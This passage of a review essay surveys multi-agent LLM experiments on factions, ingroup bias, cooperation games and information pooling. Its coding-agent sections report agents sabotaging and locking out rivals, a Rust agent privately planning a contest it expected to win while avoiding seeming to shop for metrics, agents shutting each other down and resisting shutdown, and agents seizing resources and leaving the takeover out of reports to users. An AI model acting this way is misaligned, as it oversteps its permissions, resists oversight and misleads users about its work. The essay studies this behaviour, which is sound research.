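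Some studies cover parts of this question. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests how well an outside model can use logs to identify the agent responsible for a failure, which measures diagnosis rather than blame among the agents. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) examines how members of a pair divide credit for a shared success (a "harvest") and blame for a shared failure (a "capture").

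People who had taken the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for a harvest but accepted only 30% of the blame for a capture. Agents in that position took about 43% of both the credit and the blame. Agents in the riskier position claimed 66% of the credit and accepted a somewhat smaller share of the blame. The agents therefore showed less self-serving bias than people did, at least in the safer position. Because the game was played in pairs, it cannot show whether several agents would unite against one.

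*Audit Without Verification* (2026) is the closest controlled test of blame among several agents. The experimenters planted a defect, such as a missing quality control sign-off, at a known point in a chain of agents and asked the agents where it had entered. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in 95% of cases, regardless of where the defect had entered. Its answers carried 0.046 bits of information about the true origin, out of about 2.3 possible. Claude's answers carried 0.715 bits, which made them much more useful, though still imperfect.

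Singling out one of five equally likely positions takes about 2.3 bits. If there were five, always blaming the first agent would be wrong four times out of five. The accusations still don't seem to have been self-serving, since the experimenters tested whether agents were blaming others to clear themselves and rejected that explanation. They also rejected the idea that agents blamed whoever's role matched the missing document, because GPT-4.1 Mini accused the first agent in 88% to 98% of cases whichever document was missing.

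The result shows that an agent can repeatedly blame the same colleague without good evidence or any rivalry. The agents could leave the origin blank, but did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the cases they reported.

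## Groups formed around model names and team membership

An elimination game has one winner, so every agent has a reason to look for allies. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) removed that reason in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by having whole groups win or lose together. The groups still split into factions once agents could see each agent's model family, such as Qwen or Gemma.

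The experiment builds on research with people. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted participants into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. Psychologists call these minimal groups because membership means almost nothing. Participants then divided points between other people, knowing only each person's code number and group, and could not give any to themselves. They were fairly even-handed but on average gave more to their own group, and they sometimes chose a bigger lead over the other group even when this left their own group with fewer points.

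### Two games without rivals

Del Giudice and colleagues built groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open-weight families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two agents of its choice.

In the leader election, the group wins if one candidate gets three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In the removal game, every agent must vote to remove a peer in every round, and a peer leaves if it gets about two thirds of the votes. The group wins when few enough agents remain. For example, a group of nine agents from three equal families must shrink to three. Since the rules require removals, the agents choose only whom to remove, whom to contact and whose lead to follow.

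The scoring gives no agent a reason to favour its own model family, but the agents may not have recognised this. The removal prompt omits the fact that removed agents share in the win. The election prompt makes the leader the group's only channel to humans, and agents may have wanted that power.

The experimenters varied what the agents were told about each other. Some groups saw no model family names, some saw the true ones, and others saw shuffled names, so every agent had a false label. Further groups saw colours, such as teal and coral, instead of names. Each setting had 50 runs.

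### Detecting a faction

Del Giudice and colleagues measure how often an agent casts the vote that another agent sent it in the previous round. If agent A sends its vote to agent B in four rounds, and B casts that same vote in the following round three times, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.75. They then compare the average strength of links between agents with the same label and links between agents with different labels. In the nine-agent election with equal families and true names, same-label links were on average 2.5 times as strong as different-label links.

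For a second measure, an algorithm clusters agents by their matching votes without using the labels. A score then shows how well the clusters fit the labels, from about 0 for a chance match to 1 for a perfect one. A setting counts as factional only if each measure passes two statistical tests. The table shows the range of cluster scores across group sizes.

| What agents saw | Leader election | Removal game |
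|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled colours | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

All 24 experiments with visible model family names produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. Factions also formed in every experiment that used colours as labels, so the names' reputations can't be the cause. When the names were false, the clusters matched the false names and had little relation to the real families.

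Both measures reflect contact as well as influence. Two agents that never write to each other count as having no agreement, so agents that wrote only to their own side would look like a faction even if outsiders would have followed them just as readily. B also counts as following A when it would have cast the same vote anyway. To check for influence, Del Giudice and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to its peers' votes, given what it had just read. Votes from the model's own family had almost no advantage without labels and a larger one with them, and this advantage again followed the names even when they were false.

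The messages show the same pattern. No agent mentioned a model family when there were no labels, but about 60% of election messages did when the labels gave true names. One Qwen model with a false GPT label wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". The models had little basis for doubting their labels. When asked which family they belonged to, they answered correctly 35% of the time without a label, and repeated a false label 78% of the time when given one.

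Language models may have learned this habit from people. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found that text commonly used for training favours "us" over "them", and that 44 models favoured the ingroup about as much as people do on average. The agents otherwise differed only in their numbers, so they could also have used the labels to coordinate. This explanation fits the removal game particularly well, because with equal families the group can win by keeping one family and removing the rest. But it doesn't explain why agents with a common goal would each back their own family instead of settling on one.

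### The cost, and hiding the labels

Del Giudice and colleagues report that true family names cut the success rate from 96% to 81%. Groups also used 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, the small units of text that models produce. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between settings.

| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true names | Rounds without labels | Rounds with true names |
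|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Removal game | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Removal game | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Removal game | 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |

The 96% and 81% match the averages of the first five rows. Including the 25-agent removal game, which almost no group won, would lower them to 81% and 67%.

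High voting thresholds probably account for much of the harm. In a group of nine agents, a candidate needs seven votes to become leader, so a family of three can block anyone. It could not block a candidate alone if five votes were enough.

Factions also lowered success on a task with right and wrong answers, in which groups elected a representative to answer graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. Using true model names cut the success rate from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with twelve. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later, after two Qwen agents had sent it the wrong answer, it adopted that answer. The group elected the agent that the first Qwen agent had voted for and got the question wrong.

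The remedy is to hide the labels from the agents while the controlling program keeps them for routing and auditing. This is easy to do, and it removed the factions entirely in these games. Trying to remove the bias from the model itself seems to do more damage. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced "us versus them" bias to particular connections inside four older GPT-2 and Llama models. Altering those connections reduced the bias but also substantially lowered the models' scores on three language tests.

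Del Giudice and colleagues suggest showing agents only descriptions of each other's relevant capabilities, but they did not test this. If the word "teal" can split a group, a shared description such as "good at mathematics" might also split one.

### Loyalty without labels

In *Agent Island*, Murphy found that even with labels hidden, anonymous jurors were about 8 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own provider. The two results can be reconciled, because a group can have a mild preference without splitting into factions. If two finalists are otherwise evenly matched, a juror with an 8-point preference would choose the one from its own provider 58% of the time instead of 50%.

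Del Giudice and colleagues found a similar ratio in one setting without labels. In the 12-agent election with equal families, links within a family were 1.16 times as strong as links between families, but this difference was too small to count as a faction. The difference disappeared when all the models used the same sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. The preference may therefore have come from models in the same family behaving alike rather than recognizing each other, although a change of that size could also be due to chance.

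Writing style may also reveal which family a model belongs to. Models assigned higher probability to messages from their own family, whatever the labels said. The largest average advantage was 0.07 units of log-probability per character, or 7 over 100 characters, which makes a message of that length about 1,100 times as probable. Even a short message can therefore strongly indicate its origin, but the agents in these games made little use of this. Jurors in Agent Island have far more text to judge. One game's log runs to about 221,000 characters, including long pitches from every player.

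The experiments also used different models. Murphy's effect was clearest among OpenAI's closed models, while Del Giudice and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Their agents from the same family were copies of one model, so if similarity alone produced strong loyalty, these copies should have shown it without labels. Showing Agent Island's jurors true provider names in some games and false names in others would separate the effect of a name from the effect of a shared style.

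### When favouritism has a price

An agent that votes for its own model family in an election gives up nothing directly. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) shows that it matters whether favoring one's group means giving something up. Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and asked each agent to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version the agent could keep none of the points, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked.

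Chen also gave agents written histories of ten earlier rounds. In one history, each group favoured itself. In another, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table shows how many more points an agent gave to its own group than to the other. The two columns with histories come from the costly version with group labels hidden, though agents could still recognize individuals by name.

| Model | Label only, free | Label only, costly | Groups favoured themselves | Own group favoured the other |
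|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that agents copy what they have seen their group do. This could explain how factions grow in the games that Del Giudice and colleagues designed, because a few early votes along family lines would give the other agents a pattern to follow. Chen's conclusion also suggests that a group of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents might never form factions, because both models shared equally from the first round.

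The results of the free and costly versions differ partly because agents in the costly version kept some points for themselves, which left less to divide unequally. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points. In one test, agents kept about four points and gave roughly 4.3 to their own side and 1.7 to the other. The gap was about 2.6 points, but their own side still received 72% of what they gave away. Most agents with a history kept fewer than three points, so they had more to divide, which also makes the effect of history look larger.

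An individual's record of generosity could outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favored the member of their own group.

Results in other minimal-group experiments also depend heavily on the prompt. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 agents into two groups and found that the agents favoured their own group. The bias vanished when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B refused to divide points between named groups 24% of the time, but only about 2% when the prompt gave it a personality. An analysis that drops refusals would therefore miss many cases in which a model objected to the task.

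### Teams that compete for the highest score

None of these agents could win a prize by beating another team. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) came closer with a tournament of prisoner's dilemma games. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. The prompt called the moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid hinting at the right one.

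Six copies of a model played under three sets of rules:

- **No teams:** everyone played everyone, and each agent's goal was the highest personal score.
- **Rivals only:** two teams of three played only against each other, and the goal was the highest team score.
- **Teammates and rivals:** the same teams played everyone, and the goal was the highest team and personal score.

Tonini and Galke ran each version five times per model. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

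| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 agents cooperated most when they had both teammates and rivals. Tonini and Galke attribute the increase mainly to matches between teammates, especially for Phi-4. Cooperation with rivals did not rise consistently. When agents played only rivals, cooperation compared with the version without teams was about the same for Qwen3, lower for Phi-4 and higher for Cogito, the model that understood the game least well.

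The goals alone could produce this pattern. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating raises the team's score even without a rival. Refusing to cooperate with an outsider always earns the team more. Sharing facts within a team benefits it for the same reason.

The experiment therefore cannot show that competition between teams raised cooperation within them. Showing this would require a version in which teams had a common score but no opponent, like the one De Dreu and colleagues used with students. The agents also could not talk to each other, so the tournament did not test whether rivalry affects what they share.

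Tonini and Galke also report that agents cooperated more on the first move of a match, when the prompt hid the opponent's identity, if the tournament included both teammates and rivals. Compared with a tournament without teams, the cooperation rate rose from 27% to 39% for Qwen3 and from 29% to 43% for Phi-4. They take this as support for the idea that such a structure encourages cooperation with unfamiliar partners. But each agent had two teammates and three rivals, so an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of being a teammate. Agents could have cooperated more for that reason, without trusting outsiders any more.

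### Threats and attacks from another group

Rivalry can also involve hostility. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 25 agents in a simulated town into two arbitrary groups and let them plan, meet and talk for three simulated days. Agents acted with more hostility when they believed the other group threatened their safety and resources. A threat to their values and traditions had about half that effect, and added almost nothing when agents already believed their safety and resources were threatened. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups reduced later hostility.

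The experimenters created these fears by repeatedly inserting statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" into the agents' context. In the comparison condition, the statements denied any threat. The experiment shows how agents respond to beliefs about an enemy, but not whether competing for a prize would lead them to form such beliefs.

Chen's agents saw a record of attacks by the other group, which had excluded them, blamed them and taken their points over five scripted rounds. This had no consistent effect on how much the 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 for GPT-5.1.

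When Chen added a neutral third team and let agents spend 3 of their 10 points to switch, many left instead. All the GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agents left the group under attack, and most of the agents that left, across all models, joined the neutral team. For 13 of the 15 models, no agent left when there was no attack.

Attacks from within the group did more damage. After two members had targeted an agent while the rest went along with it, most models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points, even when they could have given them to members who had not taken part. Fifteen quiet rounds alone did little to repair this. After those rounds, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.1 if the attackers had apologized, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them.

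## Coding agents with conflicting orders

Most of the agents described so far were competing in a game or knew they belonged to a group. Coding agents in ordinary work usually have no score to beat and may not know that another agent exists. They can still become rivals if their users want different things from the same software. Anthropic tested this in its August 2026 report on multi-agent systems. The agents soon assumed the others were hostile, and in many runs one agent locked the others out.

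### Three orders for one program

Each run used three agents, all copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a program written in Python. Anthropic told one agent to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. It gave them four hours and did not tell them about each other. Anthropic did 120 runs with each of six models.

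Each order makes sense alone, and only someone who sees all three can tell that they conflict. An agent that has just installed its Rust version may find a few minutes later that the server is running TypeScript. The cause could be a fault, a colleague with other instructions or an attack. According to Anthropic, all the models quickly assumed that somebody was impeding them on purpose. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged the others' more and more aggressively. They saw a hostile motive where there was a more innocent explanation, as the AI Village agents did when they took GPT-5's silence for guilt.

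Anthropic describes no prize for beating another agent and no suggestion of sabotage. But the server could run only one version of the program, so if one agent succeeded, the other two failed. The conflict was therefore zero-sum, even though the agents were not rewarded for outperforming each other.

Some agents recognized that the others might be legitimate. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but it weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

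### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if a lockout ended it, by withdrawal if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. The other runs were still unsettled after four hours.

Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of their runs (about 118 of 120) in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next-best record, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview ended within two hours. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the most combative. They settled about 60% of their runs by force, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*, and left dozens of others unsettled.

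The 98% figure is based only on how the runs ended. Mythos agents often locked the others out first, then restored their access and agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and may resort to force sooner.

Anthropic blames the older models' record on their failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the runs that ended well, agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologized, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in written notes and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

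### A contest for ownership

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict themselves by comparing how well the program performed in each language, instead of asking the people who gave the orders to decide. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the codebase.

The Rust agent had planned the contest expecting to win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and in its private thoughts it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", that is, choosing whichever measure suited it.

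An agent that needs its rivals' consent can look for a test that seems fair and that it is likely to win. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of completing its order if the fight continues, while a speed test gives the Rust agent an 80% chance and the others 10% each. All three then do better by accepting the test than by fighting, though the Rust agent gains by far the most. The Go and TypeScript agents would do better still by insisting on a random draw, which would give each a 33% chance.

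The Rust agent's secrecy may not have made much difference. All three agents ran on the same model, so the other two could probably also predict that Rust, a language designed for speed, would do well in a performance test.

When the losing agents conceded, they gave up a choice that belonged to their users. Someone who asks for TypeScript may have reasons that a performance test doesn't measure, such as a team that knows the language. A blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), points out that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. A lockout would have had the same result for those two. The contest was less destructive, but the agents still chose which user would win. In the pricing experiment from the same report, sellers also reached an agreement at the expense of customers who had no part in it.

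The post recommends rules that agents cannot renegotiate. A system should stop and call a human when agents repeatedly overwrite each other's work, and agents should not decide among themselves whether they have done what the user wanted. The post also recommends denying agents administrator rights, which Anthropic's agents had. These precautions are sensible, but the language experiment did not test them.

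### Building a game together

Anthropic also gave larger groups, of 10 to 80 agents, the common task of building a text-based fantasy browser game in 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups formed their own teams, some had set roles, and some took assignments from an agent designated as CEO. How the groups were organized made little difference, and all the games were bad.

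To change the shared program, an agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits that takes effect once somebody merges it into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents had merged by the end. It also measured code sharing, which reflects how much agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent has worked on, this measure takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files of which the agent wrote a larger part. If p is the proportion of a file that the agent wrote, a literal reading of this definition gives:

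code sharing = sum of p(1 − p) over all files ÷ sum of p over all files

An agent that works alone on its files scores 0, and one that writes half of every file scores 0.5. If an agent writes all of one file and a tenth of another, it scores 0.09/1.1, or about 0.08, so one small edit doesn't make it look collaborative. But if it writes a tenth of ten other files, its score rises to 0.45, even if those files are very short. The definition is unclear, according to the LessWrong summary. Anthropic may instead have weighted each file by how much of the agent's own code it contains, in which case edits to short files would count for less.

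Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and groups of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged. The agents worked on the same files and often abandoned their changes when they clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent kept almost entirely to its own files, which makes clashes much less likely. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged a large share of their changes and did a fair amount of work on each other's files.

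Keeping to separate files is different from hoarding. The code was in a shared repository, all the agents had the same order, and none gained by keeping others out. Human programmers also divide up files to avoid clashes. An agent would be hoarding if it concealed how its part worked or rejected useful changes to stay in control, but neither measure can detect this. The report's hidden-profile tests, in which groups usually chose the wrong option with most models, are more informative about unshared facts.

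### When both orders can be met

Anthropic does not report a version of the language experiment with compatible orders, such as three separate repairs to the same program. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the sabotage came from the conflicting orders and how much from sharing a server with unknown agents.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents whose separate orders could both be met. In one illustration, one user wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants the option of descending order. Each agent may rewrite the same line of code to suit its own user, although a single line could satisfy both.

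The table shows how often the final program satisfied both users. In overlapping tasks, the orders required changes to the same code. In linked tasks, the agents wrote separate parts that had to work together.

| Model | Task | One agent with both orders | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Overlapping | 62% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Linked | 86% | 57% |
| Open-weight models (average) | Overlapping | 60% | 19% |
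| Open-weight models (average) | Linked | 72% | 53% |

Each agent usually fulfilled its own user's order, so the failures came mainly from combining the work. Telling agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They generally discussed the right subjects, but often read messages too late or did not do what they had agreed to do.

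Mediratta and colleagues attribute these failures to poor coordination and do not report sabotage, which suggests that agents do not attack each other merely because they work on the same code. However, the two agents worked separately and their changes were combined afterwards, so they had less opportunity to attack each other than agents competing for a running server have.

Agents can also clash when their orders are compatible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes an accidental "turf war" during internal use. A faulty setup placed agents solving maths problems in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many shut others down and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was stopping them, so not all were reacting to a perceived rival.

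Such clashes made up less than 0.01% of the model responses that Anthropic monitored. The monitoring covered most of the company's internal use, and many of those agents may not have shared a workspace with another agent, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents clash when they do share one.

Agents can also obstruct each other without showing hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent's attempt to get its share left less for everyone, as at the overfished lake.

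### Taking what another task needs

All of Anthropic's agents were Claude models, and each run of the language experiment used three copies of the same model. Copies may predict each other and agree on a truce more easily than agents from different companies would. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, but *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a related conflict with 17 models from six families.

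In each of their 268 cases, an agent receives a task that needs something an existing task is already using, such as computer memory or a meeting room. The existing task is an ordinary program or booking, so it can't act against the agent. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. Among agents using the coding tool Claude Code, the rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max. This behaviour is therefore not specific to Anthropic's models, and it doesn't require an opponent the agent believes is hostile.

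A language model that reviewed the logs flagged deliberate interference in 68.5% of runs in which the agent explicitly recognized the conflict, and in 36.1% of the rest, so failure to notice the conflict does not explain most of the damage. Adding a one-sentence request to avoid affecting existing work reduced successful takeovers, but they still occurred in 38.2% of runs. These rates come from cases built to produce a conflict, and Xie and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates of how often it happens in practice.

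When an agent had deliberately taken over a resource and finished its task, its final message to the user mentioned neither the conflict nor the takeover in 31.9% of cases. In one example, a Qwen3.8-Max agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free a room for a client meeting, then told the user only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

This is withholding, since the user needs to know about the cancelled meeting. Xie and colleagues call it "deceptive concealment", but they infer deception from the omission alone. If agents were hiding misconduct, they should have left things out more often when told to protect existing work than when told they could stop other processes. The rates were nearly the same, at 32.8% and 31.2%. Many of these agents may have just reported the result without saying how they got it.

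## Scattered facts and rewards for sharing them

The ClashBench agents that took over a resource without telling the user may not have realized that the user needed to know. Groups of agents leave out information for the same reason. When each member holds part of the evidence, the group often settles on the wrong answer, even if every member would gain from the right one.

### Four agents and two candidates

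Suppose four agents will share a bonus if they hire the better of two candidates, Ana and Ben. Ben has three strengths, and all four agents know about them. Ana has five. All the agents know about one of these, and each agent also knows about one that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows of two strengths for Ana and three for Ben, and starts out preferring Ben.

An agent will prefer Ana once it knows four of her strengths. The table shows how many strengths an agent knows after some of the agents have each mentioned their private fact.

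| Agents that speak up | Strengths of Ana that a speaker knows | Strengths of Ana that a silent agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | – |

Three agents have to share their facts before all four prefer Ana. The first to share has little reason to think its fact matters, since that agent still prefers Ben afterward.

Ana's strengths are also less likely to come up by chance. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. A private fact then comes up 30% of the time, but a fact all four agents know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). On average, the discussion will cover 2.3 of Ben's three strengths and only 2.0 of Ana's five. At least three of the four private facts will come up about 8% of the time.

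Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups pool facts scattered among their members. Students in groups of four chose the best of three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes and the others had four each. When every member read about all the attributes, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member read about only two of the best candidate's positive attributes, although the group as a whole had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose that candidate. The students had no reason to compete with each other, and the experimenters had warned them that other members might have different information.

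Discussion mostly reinforced the opinions members arrived with. In groups whose information favoured one weaker candidate, support for that candidate rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven of the 38 groups found the best candidate, but all seven happened to include at least two members who already preferred him.

Stasser and Titus suggest two reasons why groups overlook facts that only some members know. A fact that more people know has more chances to come up, and people tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their current preference. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have too much information to remember. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, people may also repeat familiar facts because it makes them look capable. Competition can worsen the problem, as Toma and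 Butera found with students racing to solve a case, but groups also fail to pool what they know without it.

### Language models with the same problem

Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks, for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026, first posted in 2025). They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from research on people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's facts.

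Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after a group discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy. Newer models have replaced most of these.

To find out what was going wrong, Li and colleagues gave groups of GPT-4.1 agents different instructions on three of the tasks.

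| Condition | Agents that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 23.3% |
| Told to be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Told to be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Told that members have different information | 36.7% |
| Told to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Single agents with all the facts | 73.3% |

Asking the agents to cooperate made almost no difference, which suggests that they were already willing to. Telling them that their information differed helped more, presumably because an agent that assumes everyone has the same facts has no reason to list them.

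In a further test on 18 tasks, the program attached everything an agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. The starting accuracies were unusually low, since GPT-4.1 averaged 32% on the benchmark's four-agent tasks and Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55% on the whole benchmark. Forced disclosure would therefore probably raise accuracy by less across all the tasks, though still by a large amount.

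A milder remedy worked nearly as well for GPT-4.1. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and voted. This raised accuracy on the same 18 tasks to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

One agent that argues against the others can also raise or lower a group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent, accuracy on the original three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Friction within a group therefore doesn't always worsen its decisions, and an experimenter can't assume that a competitive reward will do so.

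The prompt's limit of one or two sentences per message may have caused some of the omissions. Agents had 15 rounds to mention everything, but an agent with room for only one point will often respond to the last speaker instead of raising something new.

Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models for its report on multi-agent systems. Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two job applicants or two investments, in 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. Single agents given all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

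If a majority means at least three votes out of four, agents voting by coin toss would succeed 31% of the time. Most of the models therefore did about as well as chance or worse, which is expected when the common facts favor the wrong choice. Mythos 5's result suggests that better models can largely overcome the problem. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the other groups never heard the decisive facts or heard them and ignored them.

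### What would count as hoarding

Suppose four GPT-4.1 agents work on one of these tasks, with a prize for the best individual decision. They mention few of their private facts, and 23% of their decisions are correct. The agents did just as badly without a prize, so the low score is not evidence that competition made them hoard information. If they had been right 28% of the time under a pooled reward, rivalry would explain at most 5 points of the 77-point shortfall from perfect accuracy.

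A low baseline can also hide the effect of rivalry. GPT-4.1 agents were wrong 96% of the time on the 18 tasks, so competition could hardly make them do worse. Mythos 5 would be a better subject because its groups usually succeed, so a drop in their success rate would be easier to detect.

Neither Anthropic nor Li and colleagues varied the reward in this way. In a comparison study with people, Li and colleagues paid each participant $1 for a correct answer and another $1 if their whole group was correct. Everyone therefore gained by sharing, yet only 38.5% were right after discussion, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start.

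The settlement experiment avoids this problem because Shi compared groups with shared goals and groups with rival goals under the same rules. Ordinary forgetfulness would affect both, so it can't explain why the rivals sent fewer messages.

### Training agents to tell and to ask

If agents leave out facts because they can't judge what others need, training might teach them to judge this better. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called CoSIR. Its rewards are used to adjust the model's weights, unlike the $1,000 bonus in the company game.

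The training game uses a table that rates four options on five attributes. Each rating is −1, 0 or +1, and the option with the highest total is best. Two to four agents each see part of the table, talk for several rounds and then answer privately. In 45% of games, the ratings everyone can see favour a wrong option, as in a hidden profile.

The game is simple enough for the program to calculate what each agent should believe. It considers every complete table that fits the ratings agent i has seen or heard, K_i, and works out how often each option comes first. If y* is the correct option, the agent should give it the probability P(y* | K_i). Chen and colleagues then define the team's surprisal, a measure of how far its members are from the answer:

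Φ = −Σ log₂ P(y* | K_i), summed over all agents

A message is worth the amount by which it reduces Φ. Suppose two listeners each assign the correct option a probability of 1/4, and a message raises this to 1/2. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. Repeating a rating that both listeners already know is worth nothing.

The program then multiplies the value by 0.7, because listeners randomly miss 30% of ordinary messages. It also deducts 0.01 for each rating in the message to discourage padding. The message in the example therefore earns 1.39.

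A true rating can be temporarily misleading, for instance if it reveals the best option's only weakness. The sender then loses only the 0.01, so agents don't learn to suppress such facts. An invented rating never earns a positive reward, even if it happens to be correct, and carries an extra penalty of 0.04.

An agent that asks for information earns a reward based on what a truthful answer would be worth to everyone except the agent that gives it, up to 2 bits. The program multiplies this value by the chance that the agent with the answer will get another turn. The asking agent receives the reward whether or not anybody replies, but an agent that could answer and doesn't loses 0.10 on each turn it leaves the request waiting. Agents also earn rewards for using what they have heard to choose an option and add up the ratings.

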